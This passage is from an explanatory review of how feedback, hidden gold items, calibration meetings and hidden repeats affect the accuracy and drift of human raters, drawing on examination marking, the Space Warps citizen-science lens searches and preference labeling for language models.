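In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) tested whether feedback prevents drift among markers scoring essays for the Golden State Examination, a Californian high school test. They estimated each marker's severity in five successive periods. During the marking, they gave feedback to the table leaders, who each supervised a group of markers. The table leaders interpreted the feedback and passed it on to their markers.

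The markers' scores drifted towards the mean. The planned comparison between feedback and no feedback failed, and Hoskens and Wilson believed the cause was contamination at the level of the table leaders, which probably means the two conditions did not stay separate once the information reached those leaders.

This failure is weak evidence about whether feedback works, but it is a useful warning to anyone planning a similar test. Suppose the company gives feedback to a random half of its 50 raters, and 40% of the other half hear it from a team leader or a colleague and respond just as strongly. The measured difference will be only 60% of the true effect, so the company could easily conclude that useful feedback doesn't work. It would need about 2.8 times as many raters (1/0.6²) to detect the effect as well as it could if the feedback hadn't spread.

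Assigning whole teams to one condition or the other makes leaks less likely, but it also costs precision, because raters on the same team tend to resemble each other. If ρ is the share of the variation between raters that comes from differences between teams, n raters in teams of m provide about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent raters. The variation between teams in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* implies a ρ of about 0.2 for accuracy. At that value, 50 raters in five teams of ten are worth about 18 independent raters. This is as large a loss of precision as the 40% leak causes, but it doesn't bias the result towards zero. Even so, five teams are too few for a convincing comparison, since one unusual team leader could account for the whole difference.

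It would be better to have the software, rather than team leaders, show feedback to randomly chosen raters. The company should also tell team leaders not to discuss the feedback, and ask raters afterwards what they heard. If raters work side by side or share a chat group, the company could instead introduce feedback to one team at a time in random order, and compare how each team changes with how the teams still waiting change. Every team would get the feedback eventually, so leaders would have less reason to pass it on early.

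### Does feedback make markers more accurate?

Sykes and colleagues ran their experiment outside live marking. They had 33 experienced examiners mark 100 answers to a 30-mark question from GCSE English, an examination that English pupils usually take at 16. The examiners marked a batch of 20 answers a day for five days. All of them received feedback by email on their second batch before starting the third, and about half received two further rounds.

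The average error was 2.55 marks on the first day and 2.43 on the second. It fell to 2.02 after the first feedback and to 1.75 on the fourth day, then rose to 1.88. Examiners who received all three rounds of feedback did no better than those who received one. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees also made almost all their progress after the first round, though their task was to judge their own confidence.

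Because every examiner received the first round of feedback, the experiment can't show that feedback caused the improvement. Practice may have helped, or some batches may have been easier. Five days is also too short to show whether further feedback would prevent drift in week six.

The experiment also compared two kinds of feedback. Some examiners saw how far each of their marks was from the official one. Others saw only which marks were unusually harsh or generous by their own standards. Neither kind was clearly better, but each group had only seven to nine examiners. If the second kind works as well, organisers could make raters more consistent while revealing much less about the gold answers.

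Examination boards have a reason to value consistency over accuracy. They can correct for a steadily harsh or generous examiner by **scaling**, which means adding marks to that examiner's scripts or subtracting them. Suppose an examiner is always two marks too harsh and the board plans to add two. If feedback halfway through makes the examiner one mark too generous, the later scripts will end up three marks too high. Sykes and colleagues cite several studies in which examiners overcorrected like this, including Hoskens and Wilson's. An organiser who plans to adjust for severity statistically should either withhold feedback from steady raters or re-estimate their severity after each round of feedback.

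Raters who are left alone don't always stay consistent. Pinot de Moira and colleagues (2002) found that some examiners' severity drifted a little even after the usual training.

*Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* (Attali, 2020) reports more encouraging results. In two experiments, newly trained markers received immediate feedback on about a quarter of the responses they scored, while a control group received none. The feedback either explained the correct score in prose or listed the response's strengths and weaknesses in a structured form. Feedback improved accuracy, and the structured form worked at least as well as the prose.

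These markers were new and had the most to learn, so the benefit may be smaller for people who have been marking for weeks. The feedback they received also explained the score, whereas Sykes and colleagues sent graphs of errors. That may be one reason why frequent feedback helped the new markers, while repeated feedback added nothing in the study by Sykes and colleagues.

Attali also proposes a way to produce this much feedback without a panel of experts. During ordinary scoring, a system picks some responses and collects scores and explanations for them from a group of markers. It then gives the same responses to the other markers, with feedback based on a summary of what the first group wrote.

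This is much cheaper than having experts provide the correct answers, but it treats the first group's opinion as correct, so an expert should at least check the summaries before they go out.

Feedback this frequent also uses a lot of labor. If a quarter of each rater's 1,000 judgments went to the same 250 feedback items, those items would take 12,500 judgments in total, enough to label 2,500 new answers five times each. It might make sense to give feedback this often in the first week and then reduce it, much as the Fibonacci schedule for visible gold does.

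Telling markers how severe they are seems less promising than explaining individual scores. *On the same page*, a before-and-after study of doctors who examine medical students, reports that feedback on severity did not appear to reduce the differences between examiners. The doctors were interested in the feedback and agreed that a shared standard mattered, but they seemed to find it hard to adjust their marking. This may be because a severity report, like other summaries, doesn't show which marks to change.

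Training can also change how strictly examiners score without making them more accurate. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, a research review, describes an experiment by Weitz and colleagues (2014) with 21 doctors. Those who attended a 90-minute workshop, where they scored and discussed four recorded examinations, later scored more strictly than the untrained doctors but no more accurately.

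*Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback* (Wendler, Leusner and colleagues, 2019) reports that 36 experienced markers wanted immediate, concise feedback that explained why a score was wrong. The less experienced among them wanted feedback more often. This fits Attali's results, but markers' preferences are weak evidence of what works, since the doctors were interested in feedback that didn't help them.

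### Why the middle score is safe

Hoskens and Wilson observed that markers drifted towards the mean. Harsh markers may have become more lenient and lenient ones harsher, which organisers hope for if the average standard is right. Some of the drift could also be a statistical artefact. A marker who looks extremely harsh in the first period probably is harsh, but chance has probably exaggerated the estimate too, so the next estimate will tend to be closer to the average even if the marker hasn't changed.

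Markers may also have started to avoid extreme scores, a habit called **central tendency**. Monitoring gives them a reason to, because on a scale from 0 to 2, a score of 1 can never be two points off, which is the error that fails people in the qualifying test.

Suppose that out of 100 hidden scripts, 15 deserve a 0, 70 deserve a 1 and 15 deserve a 2. An honest marker uses the whole scale and makes some mistakes, while a dishonest one gives every script a 1 without reading it.

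| | Honest marker | Always gives a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 70 | 70 |
| One point off | 28 | 30 |
| Two points off | 2 | 0 |
| Average error (points) | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Best 15 scripts that receive a 2 | 10 | 0 |

The second marker looks as good as the honest one on exact matches and slightly better on average error, but provides no information about the candidates. Real markers are unlikely to go this far, but a nervous one might choose the middle score whenever in doubt, without intending to cheat.

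The rule against large errors has some value. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* reports that markers who made a two-point error while qualifying, but passed on another attempt, were later off by 0.02 points more per answer than comparable colleagues, a small difference against an average error of about 0.15 points. None of this research tested whether such rules make markers avoid extreme scores, so that effect of monitoring is plausible but unproven.

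Central tendency is easy to mistake for severity when the organisers look only at good scripts. In the severity model, a marker who avoids extremes has steps further apart. Suppose the marker in the earlier example keeps a severity of 0, but the steps move from −1 and +1 to −2 and +2. The good candidate's chance of a 2 falls from 47% to 26%, just as it did when severity rose by 0.8. Organisers can see the difference in the scores of a weaker candidate, whose ability is 1 below the difficulty of the question instead of 1 above it.

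| | Average score, stronger candidate | Average score, weaker candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Week one | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Severity rises by 0.8 | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| Marker avoids extremes | 1.22 | 0.78 |

The severe marker lowers both candidates' scores, while the cautious marker nearly halves the gap between them. A model with one set of steps for all markers would not capture this, because the cautious marker's severity hasn't changed. Uto gives each marker separate steps. Hoskens and Wilson's model, as Uto describes it, allowed the steps to differ only between questions.

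The same problem could affect the company if it asked raters to grade harm on a scale instead of choosing between two labels. Raters who fear a warning could grade everything as moderate, which would hide the most dangerous answers. A simple defence is to include equal numbers of each grade among the hidden gold items. With a third of the hidden scripts at each score, the marker who always gives a 1 would match only 33% of the official scores, while the honest marker would match about 68%. If hidden gold makes up only 5% of the work, balancing it this way hardly changes the mix of scripts that markers see.

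## Volunteers searching for gravitational lenses

Balancing hidden gold takes many items of every kind, which is hard when one kind is very rare. Astronomers looking for gravitational lenses make fake ones so that they have enough. A **gravitational lens** is a galaxy or group of galaxies whose gravity bends the light of an object behind it, so that the object appears in telescope images as several copies or a stretched arc. In **Space Warps**, a project on the volunteer research website Zooniverse, members of the public search survey images for lenses.

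*Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) describes the first search, in which about 37,000 volunteers made 11 million judgments on about 430,000 images over eight months. The astronomers expected to find roughly 100 lenses.

### Fake lenses and instant answers

The astronomers mixed two kinds of training image into the stream, fake lenses and empty images. To make a fake lens, they took a real survey image and added the arcs that one of its galaxies would produce if a bright object lay behind that galaxy. The empty images were real ones in which experts had found nothing that could be a lens.

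Volunteers clicked on anything that looked like a lens and otherwise moved on. Immediately after each training image, a pop-up showed whether they were right. They got credit for a fake lens only if they clicked on its arcs, so picking the wrong galaxy didn't earn them positive feedback.

| Images judged by the volunteer | Share that were training images |
|---|---|
| First 20 | 40% |
| Next 20 | about 30% |
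| Next 20 | 20% |
| All later ones | 10% |

Half the training images were fake lenses, so a volunteer saw about nine fakes and nine empty images among the first 60. The proportion of training images started high because most newcomers had never seen a lens and had to learn quickly. Marshall and colleagues kept the rate from falling below 10% so that experienced volunteers would stay alert. They were wary of a higher starting rate because people might leave if they saw too few new images. The schedule tapers like the Fibonacci schedule in paid work, but levels off at twice that schedule's rate.

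### Turning votes into a probability

The training images also determine how much each volunteer's vote counts. The project estimates two probabilities for each person: that they say "lens" when there is one, and that they say "no lens" when there isn't. Each estimate is the number of training images of that kind they got right plus one, divided by the number they have seen plus two. A newcomer starts at 50% on both, and their votes have no effect. Someone who gets all 18 of the early training images right, nine of each kind, reaches 10/11, or 91%, on both.

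If p is the current probability that an image contains a lens, Bayes' rule changes it after a "lens" vote to

pa / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

and after a "no lens" vote to

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b]

In the first search, every image started at 1 in 5,000. If a volunteer who is right 90% of the time on both kinds says "lens", the new probability is

(0.0002 × 0.9) / (0.0002 × 0.9 + 0.9998 × 0.1) = 0.0018

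or about 1 in 550. It is still low because this volunteer would wrongly flag about 500 of every 5,000 images, and only one of the 5,000 contains a lens.

The result became the starting point for the next vote. Six "lens" votes in a row from such volunteers would raise the image's probability of containing a lens past 95%, the level at which it became a candidate. Four "no lens" votes would lower the probability below 1 in 10 million, the level at which the project stopped showing the image. Most images needed around ten votes, because most volunteers' votes carried less weight.

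A "lens" vote multiplies the odds that an image contains a lens by a/(1 − b), and a "no lens" vote multiplies them by (1 − a)/b.

| Volunteer | Lenses found | Empty images rejected | Effect of "lens" on the odds | Effect of "no lens" on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | × 9 | ÷ 9 |
| Strict | 60% | 99% | × 60 | ÷ 2.5 |
| Lenient | 95% | 60% | × 2.4 | ÷ 12 |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | none | none |

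Organisers can therefore account for a rater's criterion without trying to change it. Even a volunteer who was always wrong would be useful, because the formula reverses their votes.

The company with the chatbot could use this method to correct a drift that all its raters share. In the first section, a rater drifted from catching 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flagging 10% of harmless ones to catching 64% and wrongly flagging 4%. Suppose all five raters drift this way, a quarter of the answers are harmful, and two of the five flag a particular answer. The chance that this answer is harmful is 19% before the drift and 82% after it, because raters who demand more evidence raise fewer false alarms.

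If the company labels an answer harmful whenever the probability is above 50%, two flags are enough after the drift. The five raters then catch 94% of harmful answers, the same as before, while a majority vote would catch 75%. The company needs hidden gold to measure the drift, but it doesn't have to tell the raters anything. Like the earlier majority-vote figures, these results assume that the raters' errors are independent.

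### What the first search found

Astronomers judge a search by its **completeness**, the share of lenses it finds, and its **purity**, the share of its candidates that are lenses. In the first stage, the volunteers found about 90% of the fake lenses and wrongly accepted fewer than 1% of the empty images. When Marshall and colleagues reanalysed the votes, giving each equal weight, the share of fakes found never reached 80%.

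They estimated the purity at this stage at about 30%, but the first stage passed on 3,381 images, and with about 100 lenses expected, only around 3% of those images could contain one (slightly more if some lenses appeared in two overlapping images). The estimate was based on 450 empty training images, so one mistake among them would correspond to about 950 mistakes in the whole survey. The experts had also left lookalikes such as spiral arms and merging galaxies out of that set, which made it easier to classify than the real survey images.

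For a second stage, the astronomers fixed the rate of training images at one in three. They made these images harder by leaving out the obvious fakes and using empty images that volunteers had wrongly flagged in the first stage. The crowd then found just under 90% of the fakes and accepted none of the 201 empty images. The true error rate on empty images could still be 1.5%, which would mean about 50 false candidates among the images under review. *Space Warps II* (2015) reports 29 new lens candidates and another 30 of medium grade.

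Marshall and colleagues attribute around 60% of the missed fakes to the bad luck of being seen only by inexperienced volunteers. According to *Space Warps II*, counting only votes from the more skilled volunteers would recover 40% of the missed lenses. The company could likewise make sure that at least one of the five raters for each answer has a strong record on gold.

### Did the volunteers learn?

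Marshall and colleagues measured a volunteer's skill as the average information, in bits, that one of their votes provides about an image with a 50% chance of containing a lens. Guessing scores 0 and perfect judgment scores 1. Volunteers who judged more images had higher skill, and almost all of the most active ones scored well.

The scoring formula would produce this apparent learning even if no volunteer improved. The measured skill of a volunteer who was right 90% of the time throughout would still rise from 0 to about 0.34 bits after nine training images of each kind, and to 0.48 after fifty. Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Refining the strong lens sample with Space Warps crowd-sourced science*, acknowledge that the link between effort and skill in a later search reflects both real learning and this effect. People who are bad at the task may also give up sooner.

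The average skill of the whole crowd stayed roughly constant during the first stage, rising by 10% in the first 40 days and falling by the same amount in the last 40. The search shows that gold items are valuable for weighting votes, but it can't show that revealing their answers improved anyone's skill, because there was no group without feedback. A fairer test of learning would compare volunteers' raw accuracy on their first ten and last ten training images, using only those who stayed for, say, 50 such images.

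If volunteers learn, the estimates of their accuracy go out of date. Someone who gets 60% of the first 20 training images of each kind right and 90% of the next 20 has an estimated accuracy of 74%. A "lens" vote from this person multiplies the odds that the image contains a lens by 2.8, when it should multiply them by 9. Someone who tires and goes from 90% to 60% gets the same estimate, but their vote should multiply the odds by only 1.5.

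Underestimating a volunteer who is still learning is the safer mistake, since it mostly means collecting extra votes. But the company's raters drift. If it averaged each rater's two rates over the whole campaign, it would calculate a 49% chance of harm for an answer flagged by two of five raters, and would label the answer harmless. It should estimate the rates from recent gold only, even though those estimates will be noisier.

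### One set of images for teaching and testing

Volunteers answered each training image before they saw the correct answer, and never saw the same image twice, so memory could not inflate their scores. But with an average of 29 training images per volunteer, the project revealed the answer for each fake about 90 times and for each empty image about 1,200 times across the whole crowd. Paid raters whose jobs depend on their scores have a reason to collect and trade answers that unpaid volunteers mostly lack, so a company shouldn't reveal the same answers this often.

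A more serious problem is that the scores measure how well people find fake lenses rather than real ones. The astronomers removed fakes that would be hard to spot, which made the set better for teaching but made the search look more complete than it was. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat their completeness figures as upper limits. Volunteers can go beyond their training to some extent, since in another search they found a red arc after training mainly on blue and green ones.

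The fakes also made lenses seem far more common than they are. Even at the lowest training rate, one image in 20 contained a fake, while only about one in 4,300 survey images was expected to contain a real lens. To keep volunteers from becoming too optimistic, the website displayed the current frequency of fakes and the feedback messages repeated that real lenses are rare, but nobody tested whether this worked.

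Some extra optimism among volunteers may have been useful, since people tend to miss very rare targets. The weighting also accounts for it, because a volunteer who flags too much will flag too many empty training images, and their "lens" votes will count for less. This works only if the empty training images are as likely to draw false flags as the survey images, which they weren't in the first stage.

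### The Euclid searches

The project has since moved to images from Euclid, a European space telescope. *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine A* (Walmsley, Holloway and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that began in November 2024. Neural networks picked out the most promising galaxies, and about 1,800 volunteers made 857,278 judgments on these and on a random sample of others. Experts then graded the best candidates from the volunteers and the networks, and found 497 probable or definite lenses.

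About one image in ten was a training image, and a pop-up again gave the answer. The 7,320 training images without lenses now included ring galaxies and mergers, which corrected the earlier shortage of lookalikes. The software updated its estimates for each volunteer after every vote and immediately removed images that were very unlikely to contain a lens. This made the search 20–30% more efficient than earlier ones without automatic removal. The search missed some interesting systems, according to a March 2026 update on Zooniverse.

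In a follow-up project, 769 volunteers graded about 9,000 images, mostly candidates from that search, as definite, probable, possible or not a lens. Early on, they saw up to 48 training images with much fuller feedback. For one training image, they read that a galaxy had an arc around it but the matching image on the other side was missing, and that 90% of researchers had called it a probable lens and 10% a possible one.

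These messages suit a ground truth that is only a consensus. A rater who learns that six of eight experts called an answer harmful knows it was a close call, and has less reason to change their standard because of it. Holloway and colleagues did not compare these messages with simpler ones, so the effect of the added detail is unknown.

Using four grades instead of two requires many more estimates per volunteer, but the typical volunteer made only 13 judgments. Holloway and colleagues therefore also tried treating the whole crowd as one rater, with a single set of estimates based on 2,000 judgments. This worked well for images without lenses and about as well as individual estimates for doubtful ones, but it took many more votes to confirm the definite lenses. The company could start with shared estimates and move raters to individual ones as their results on gold accumulate.

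The latest search covers about 2,000 square degrees of sky, over 30 times the area of the first Euclid search. In *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026) report more than 4.5 million volunteer judgments and 15,072 probable or definite lenses. Volunteers first sorted images into lenses and non-lenses, with instructions to include doubtful cases, and then graded the images that passed. They received feedback on fakes in the first stage and on real, expert-graded images in the second. Because the first stage still relies on fakes, a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of images with that score contain lenses.

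The astronomers now estimate completeness from random samples instead of relying on fakes. They sent experts about 3,000 random images from the two volunteer stages, regardless of how volunteers had classified them, and had volunteers inspect 50,000 random galaxies, regardless of the networks' scores. They estimate that the main search found 73% of the definite lenses, but only 34% of the definite and probable ones together. Much of the loss came from strict cut-offs, which the astronomers set because experts had time to grade only a small share of the images.

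The company could run the same check on its own labels. If its raters label 7,500 answers harmless and the panel finds 6 harmful ones in a random sample of 300 of them, the raters have missed about 150 harmful answers, give or take 60. Unlike a score on gold items, this estimate doesn't depend on whether those items resemble the rest of the work.

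## Text annotation and preference labeling for language models

In much text labeling, the ground truth is a written policy or a panel's verdict, and no later observation can prove it wrong. Whether a chatbot answer is harmful, for example, depends partly on what the company means by "harmful". By contrast, whether a galaxy bends the light of an object behind it doesn't depend on the grade experts give it.

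Revealing gold answers teaches raters the company's standard. If two raters disagree about whether a cheerful guide to climbing without ropes encourages dangerous behaviour, they will probably agree on the next such guide once they have seen the gold answer. The company needs that agreement to enforce a single rule, but it can no longer learn from these raters how many people would find such a guide dangerous.

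### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose two raters label the same 100 answers. Each labels 80 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A label is correct if it matches what the people who wrote the policy would decide after careful thought. A team leader then gives both raters one simple rule for doubtful cases. Both now label the same 80 answers correctly and the same 20 incorrectly, because they follow the same rule and it is no more accurate than they were.

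| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters right | 64 | 80 |
| Only one right | 32 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 20 |
| Agreement | 68% | 100% |
| Accuracy of each rater | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy once experts settle the disagreements | 96% | 80% |

The two raters now agree perfectly, but neither has improved. The final labels are worse because the company used disagreements to decide which answers to send to experts, and there are no longer any disagreements. If the panel applied the same rule to the gold items, even hidden gold items would show no mistakes.

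Real raters also agree on wrong labels. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two raters sorted 1,000 Arabic posts related to anxiety into categories and agreed on 511. Two reviewers then checked every post against the guidelines and changed 120 of the 511 agreed labels (23.5%). They would have missed these if they had checked only the disagreements. The final labels matched one rater's on 56% of the posts and the other's on 64%. However, the reviewers' labels are also a consensus of two people, and some of the changes may reflect a new interpretation of the categories rather than mistakes by the raters.

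### Meetings in the middle of a campaign

Many campaigns hold **calibration meetings** (in the examination boards' sense), where raters discuss items they labeled differently and agree on how to read the guidelines. Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026) describe one such meeting in *The GDN-CC Dataset*. They hired five political science students to label 300 contributions each from a French national consultation. The students split each contribution into separate points and marked passages as statements, solutions or premises (reasons). Before starting, they attended a presentation and did three practice items with explained answers.

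After a third of the work, four of the five annotators met to discuss any difficulties and the contributions that two of them had labeled very differently. The fifth received a written report.

| | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between marked passages (F1 score, averaged over contributions) | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Median accuracy on passage types | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Mean accuracy on passage types | 0.64 | 0.66 |

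"Accuracy" here seems to mean agreement between two raters, since the ordinary contributions had no answer key. The median rose much more than the mean, which suggests that raters agreed more on the typical contribution but still agreed very little on some. For example, five contributions scoring 0.50, 0.60, 0.63, 0.70 and 0.77 before a meeting, and another five scoring 0.20, 0.55, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.93 after it, would give the medians and means in the table. Organisers should therefore check the items with the lowest agreement after a meeting as well as the average.

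Meetings may not resolve disagreements about some items. The students often confused statements with premises, especially when citizens used their own beliefs or experience to justify a demand.

Lequeu and colleagues credit the meeting with the improvement, but they had no comparison group, and practice alone might have helped. Agreement can also rise when raters just review answers a second time. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), raters revised their own and each other's answers, and a standard measure of agreement rose from 0.685 to 0.731 on one of the tasks.

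*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. Two raters answered three yes/no questions about each of 120 episodes of AI agents at work, and on one question they agreed only 65% of the time. As they had planned in advance, they met once, issued a new version of the guidelines and independently relabeled all 120 episodes on that question. Agreement rose to 74%.

Even 74% is less impressive than it looks, because both raters answered "yes" at least 69% of the time and would often have agreed by luck. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this:

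κ = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_a is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The published kappa of 0.306 implies that chance alone would produce about 63% agreement. The raters therefore achieved less than a third of the possible improvement over chance, even after their meeting.

Repeated meetings before the main work may have a larger effect. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two raters classified psychological defences in conversations. They did four training rounds of ten dialogues, with a meeting and an update to the guidelines after each round. Kappa rose from 0.43 in the second round to 0.67 in the fourth, and was 0.64 in the formal labeling of 200 dialogues. But software suggested labels during the formal stage, which may have kept agreement up.

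The most stubborn person can also prevail in meetings, so *Thomson* (2026), a report on developing language models, recommends sending deadlocks to a neutral expert. It also recommends filling the calibration batch with varied, difficult cases. Such cases are good for finding gaps in the guidelines, but not for measuring raters' accuracy.

### Disagreement worth keeping

Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, wanted their raters to follow common rules but keep some of their differences. The raters looked for tweets that make an argument but leave a premise or the conclusion unstated. During training, tighter guidelines raised Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, from 0.02 on the first set of tweets to 0.45 on the third. For the main campaign, five raters labeled and discussed the same 186 tweets, after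 which the guidelines stayed fixed. Over the next four months, alpha still ranged from 0.32 to 0.76 between batches, depending mostly on who the raters were.

Pastor and Oostdijk then trained one model on majority labels and another on probabilities that preserved the raters' disagreement. On 149 new tweets, the second model found 71% of the arguments with an unstated part, and the first found 61%. The difference is only about five tweets, and the models also used different training objectives, so this is weak evidence that preserving disagreement helps.

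The reasoning behind the experiment is more convincing than its result. If five raters split three to two, a majority vote hides how close the decision was, but the company can still look up the individual votes. Raters who have already learned the panel's verdict on similar items may all give the same label, and then nobody can recover the split.

Some disagreement between raters is only confusion about the rules, and feedback should remove it. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a campaign that used about 50 pilot items to find and fix unclear guidelines, then treated later disagreement as real differences in judgment rather than confusion. It supports this by reporting that five raters all chose different labels on only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence, because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time.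 Checking whether each rater gives the same item the same label twice is more informative.

### Hidden repeats

A **hidden repeat** is an item that a rater has already labeled and later sees again without being told. It doesn't need a correct answer, so organizers can use it even when the labels are matters of taste.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, used hidden repeats in a study of writing style. Two of the researchers labeled 1,000 uses of "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which papers they came from. In each of two batches, 40 early items came back later. One researcher gave the repeated items the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%.

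Of the 138 uses that annoyed at least one of the two raters, only 19 annoyed both. Each rater agreed far more with their own earlier judgments than with the other's, so much of the disagreement was a stable difference in taste. Telling either rater the "correct" answers would have replaced that rater's taste with someone else's.

The second researcher's standard may also have changed. They found 5.6% of the uses in papers from 2026 annoying in the first batch (about 14 of 252) and 10.0% in the second (40 of 400), with no trend within either batch. They labeled the second batch on a different day, after the team had analysed the first. Seeing the results may have acted as feedback, although the rise is only about two standard errors.

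The hidden repeats could not detect this jump, because each one appeared in the same batch as its original. Organisers can check whether a meeting or a round of feedback changed their raters' standard by repeating earlier items afterwards. As another safeguard, Zamaraeva and colleagues recalculated their main results within each batch.

Organisers should also look at the direction of the changes. Suppose that in week eight the company repeats 100 random answers from week one, and a quarter of them are harmful. The table compares a rater who hasn't changed with one who drifts like the rater in the first section. It assumes that mistakes in the two weeks are independent.

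| | No drift | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Changed from harmful to harmless | 11 | 14 |
| Changed from harmless to harmful | 11 | 6 |
| Unchanged | 78 | 80 |

The drifting rater looks slightly more consistent. Only the imbalance between the two kinds of change reveals the drift. For one rater, that imbalance is just under two standard errors, so the company should pool results from many raters. It should also leave several weeks between the two showings, since raters who remember their first label will seem more consistent than they are.

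### Recurring checks and lapses of attention

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, recommend a more open check, in which raters relabel a small fixed set of training items at the start of every batch. In their own campaign, three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, and agreement fell from a multi-rater kappa of 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh.

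The three students agreed more when they labeled a tweet at around the same time. Kappa was 0.98 on tweets they all labeled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 on tweets where more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues therefore also suggest that raters finish each batch within a short period, such as 48 hours.

They tested neither recommendation, and the link with timing is only a correlation. The later batches were more spread out, but they also coincided with university tests and deadlines, and two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row. People who work at the same time may also talk to each other, which would raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

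A fixed set may also fail to reveal drift, because the students had discussed the training tweets and might remember the agreed labels even after their standard on new tweets had changed. The company could use a few familiar items to remind raters of the policy and measure drift with hidden repeats.

Individual raters can also become less accurate within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 people each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks, with a factually correct category for each photograph. For 18 people (0.7%), accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of the session to the second.

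Nine of the 18 still passed the attention checks. One person passed nine of the ten checks even though their accuracy dropped to about 15% around the middle of the session before recovering. Some of those who failed had accuracy close to chance for most of the session, so they had probably never paid attention. Ten checks per session are enough to catch such people but can easily miss a short lapse.

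Harder work may tire raters sooner. Most of Pastor and Oostdijk's raters found working more than two hours a day excruciating and noticed that their work got worse beyond that point. Showing raters the correct answers won't help when they are too tired to continue that day.

### How developers organise preference labeling

OpenAI's InstructGPT project set an early pattern for preference labeling, in which people compare answers and a reward model learns from their choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. A screening test measured, among other things, how often candidates agreed with the researchers' labels. The researchers wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and amended the instructions as the project went on.

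Screening raters for agreement has some of the same effect as revealing answers, because it selects people who already interpret the task as the organisers do. Replies to raters' questions in a chat room are also feedback, and they can change the labeling policy without anyone issuing new guidelines. If a researcher writes that sarcasm doesn't count as rudeness, raters who read the message will label differently from those who don't.

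Meta's Llama 2 paper (2023) also describes screening, with tests on the guidelines, sensitive topics, reading and writing. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document this work, quotes this description and notes that the tests concern people who wrote example answers. It is unclear whether the people who compared answers took them too. Meta did not disclose how many raters it used.

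More recent projects describe their checks in greater detail:

- *PLLuM* (2025), a Polish family of language models, used its own staff and contractors from an outside company. Candidates did a qualification task, and raters received individual reports and took part in group debriefings on errors and difficult cases.
- *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a multilingual dataset collected through a vendor. Raters had to explain every choice during training and 28% of their choices afterwards. Auditors graded the explanations, and the project removed raters who repeatedly wrote poor ones.
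- *PrivacyAlign* (2026) had raters submit their labels and reasons first. They then saw an AI-written comparison of the two answers and could revise their judgment.
- *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) allowed raters to consult search engines and chatbots under strict guidelines. It gave priority to objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded pairs when a rater could not decide between the answers.

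Auditing explanations suits preference labeling well, because a rater can give a good reason for an unusual choice. The organisers can remove careless raters without telling anyone which answer to prefer. But raters whose jobs depend on their explanations may learn to write what auditors like, or have a chatbot write the explanations for them. The multilingual project removed people for suspected use of AI.

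Asking raters for a judgment before showing them the AI's comparison protects their first label from the AI's influence, provided that the organisers keep that label. The revised label is more doubtful because the comparison isn't ground truth. It may reveal something the rater overlooked, but it can also lead many raters into the same mistake, as can a chatbot that they all consult.

None of these documents reports a controlled test of when raters should receive feedback. Developers describe their procedures, and some report high agreement, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether weekly debriefings work better than monthly ones or none at all.

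Vendors make such tests harder to run. A researcher's correction may pass through a vendor's manager and a team leader before it reaches the raters, and each of them may reword it or fail to send it to every rater. The company should ask its vendor for a dated copy of every message about how to label and a list of who received it. Otherwise, it can't tell which labels the correction influenced.

### Labels from before and after a correction

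Suppose the company finds at the end of week four that its guidelines were unclear about drug doses. About 8% of all answers mention doses. Raters flagged 30% of these as harmful before the correction and 80% after it. The share of all answers labeled harmful rises by 4 percentage points, although the chatbot hasn't changed. Like drift, this would distort a comparison between two versions of the chatbot.

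Training has a similar problem, because a model trained on all the labels together will treat an answer about doses as having roughly a 55% chance of being harmful, which matches neither version of the guidelines. If the company records which version the rater was using for each label, it can drop or correct the old labels on doses, or at least compare the chatbots within a single version.

The company should start by having the panel review every gold item about doses, before it scores anyone's work from week five. The panel may have decided the verdicts on those items under the old reading. If so, raters who follow the correction will fail hidden gold items even though their answers are right.

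The company then has to decide which ordinary items to relabel. By the end of week four, the raters have labeled about 5,000 answers, of which 400 mention doses. Relabeling those 400 five times each takes 2,000 judgments, compared with 25,000 for all 5,000. The company should also relabel a random sample of the rest, because a warning about missed doses may have made raters stricter about everything. It can judge whether labels in the sample have shifted by checking whether the new labels differ from the old ones more than raters differed from each other in the original weeks. Examination boards can make the same comparison when they rescore old scripts.

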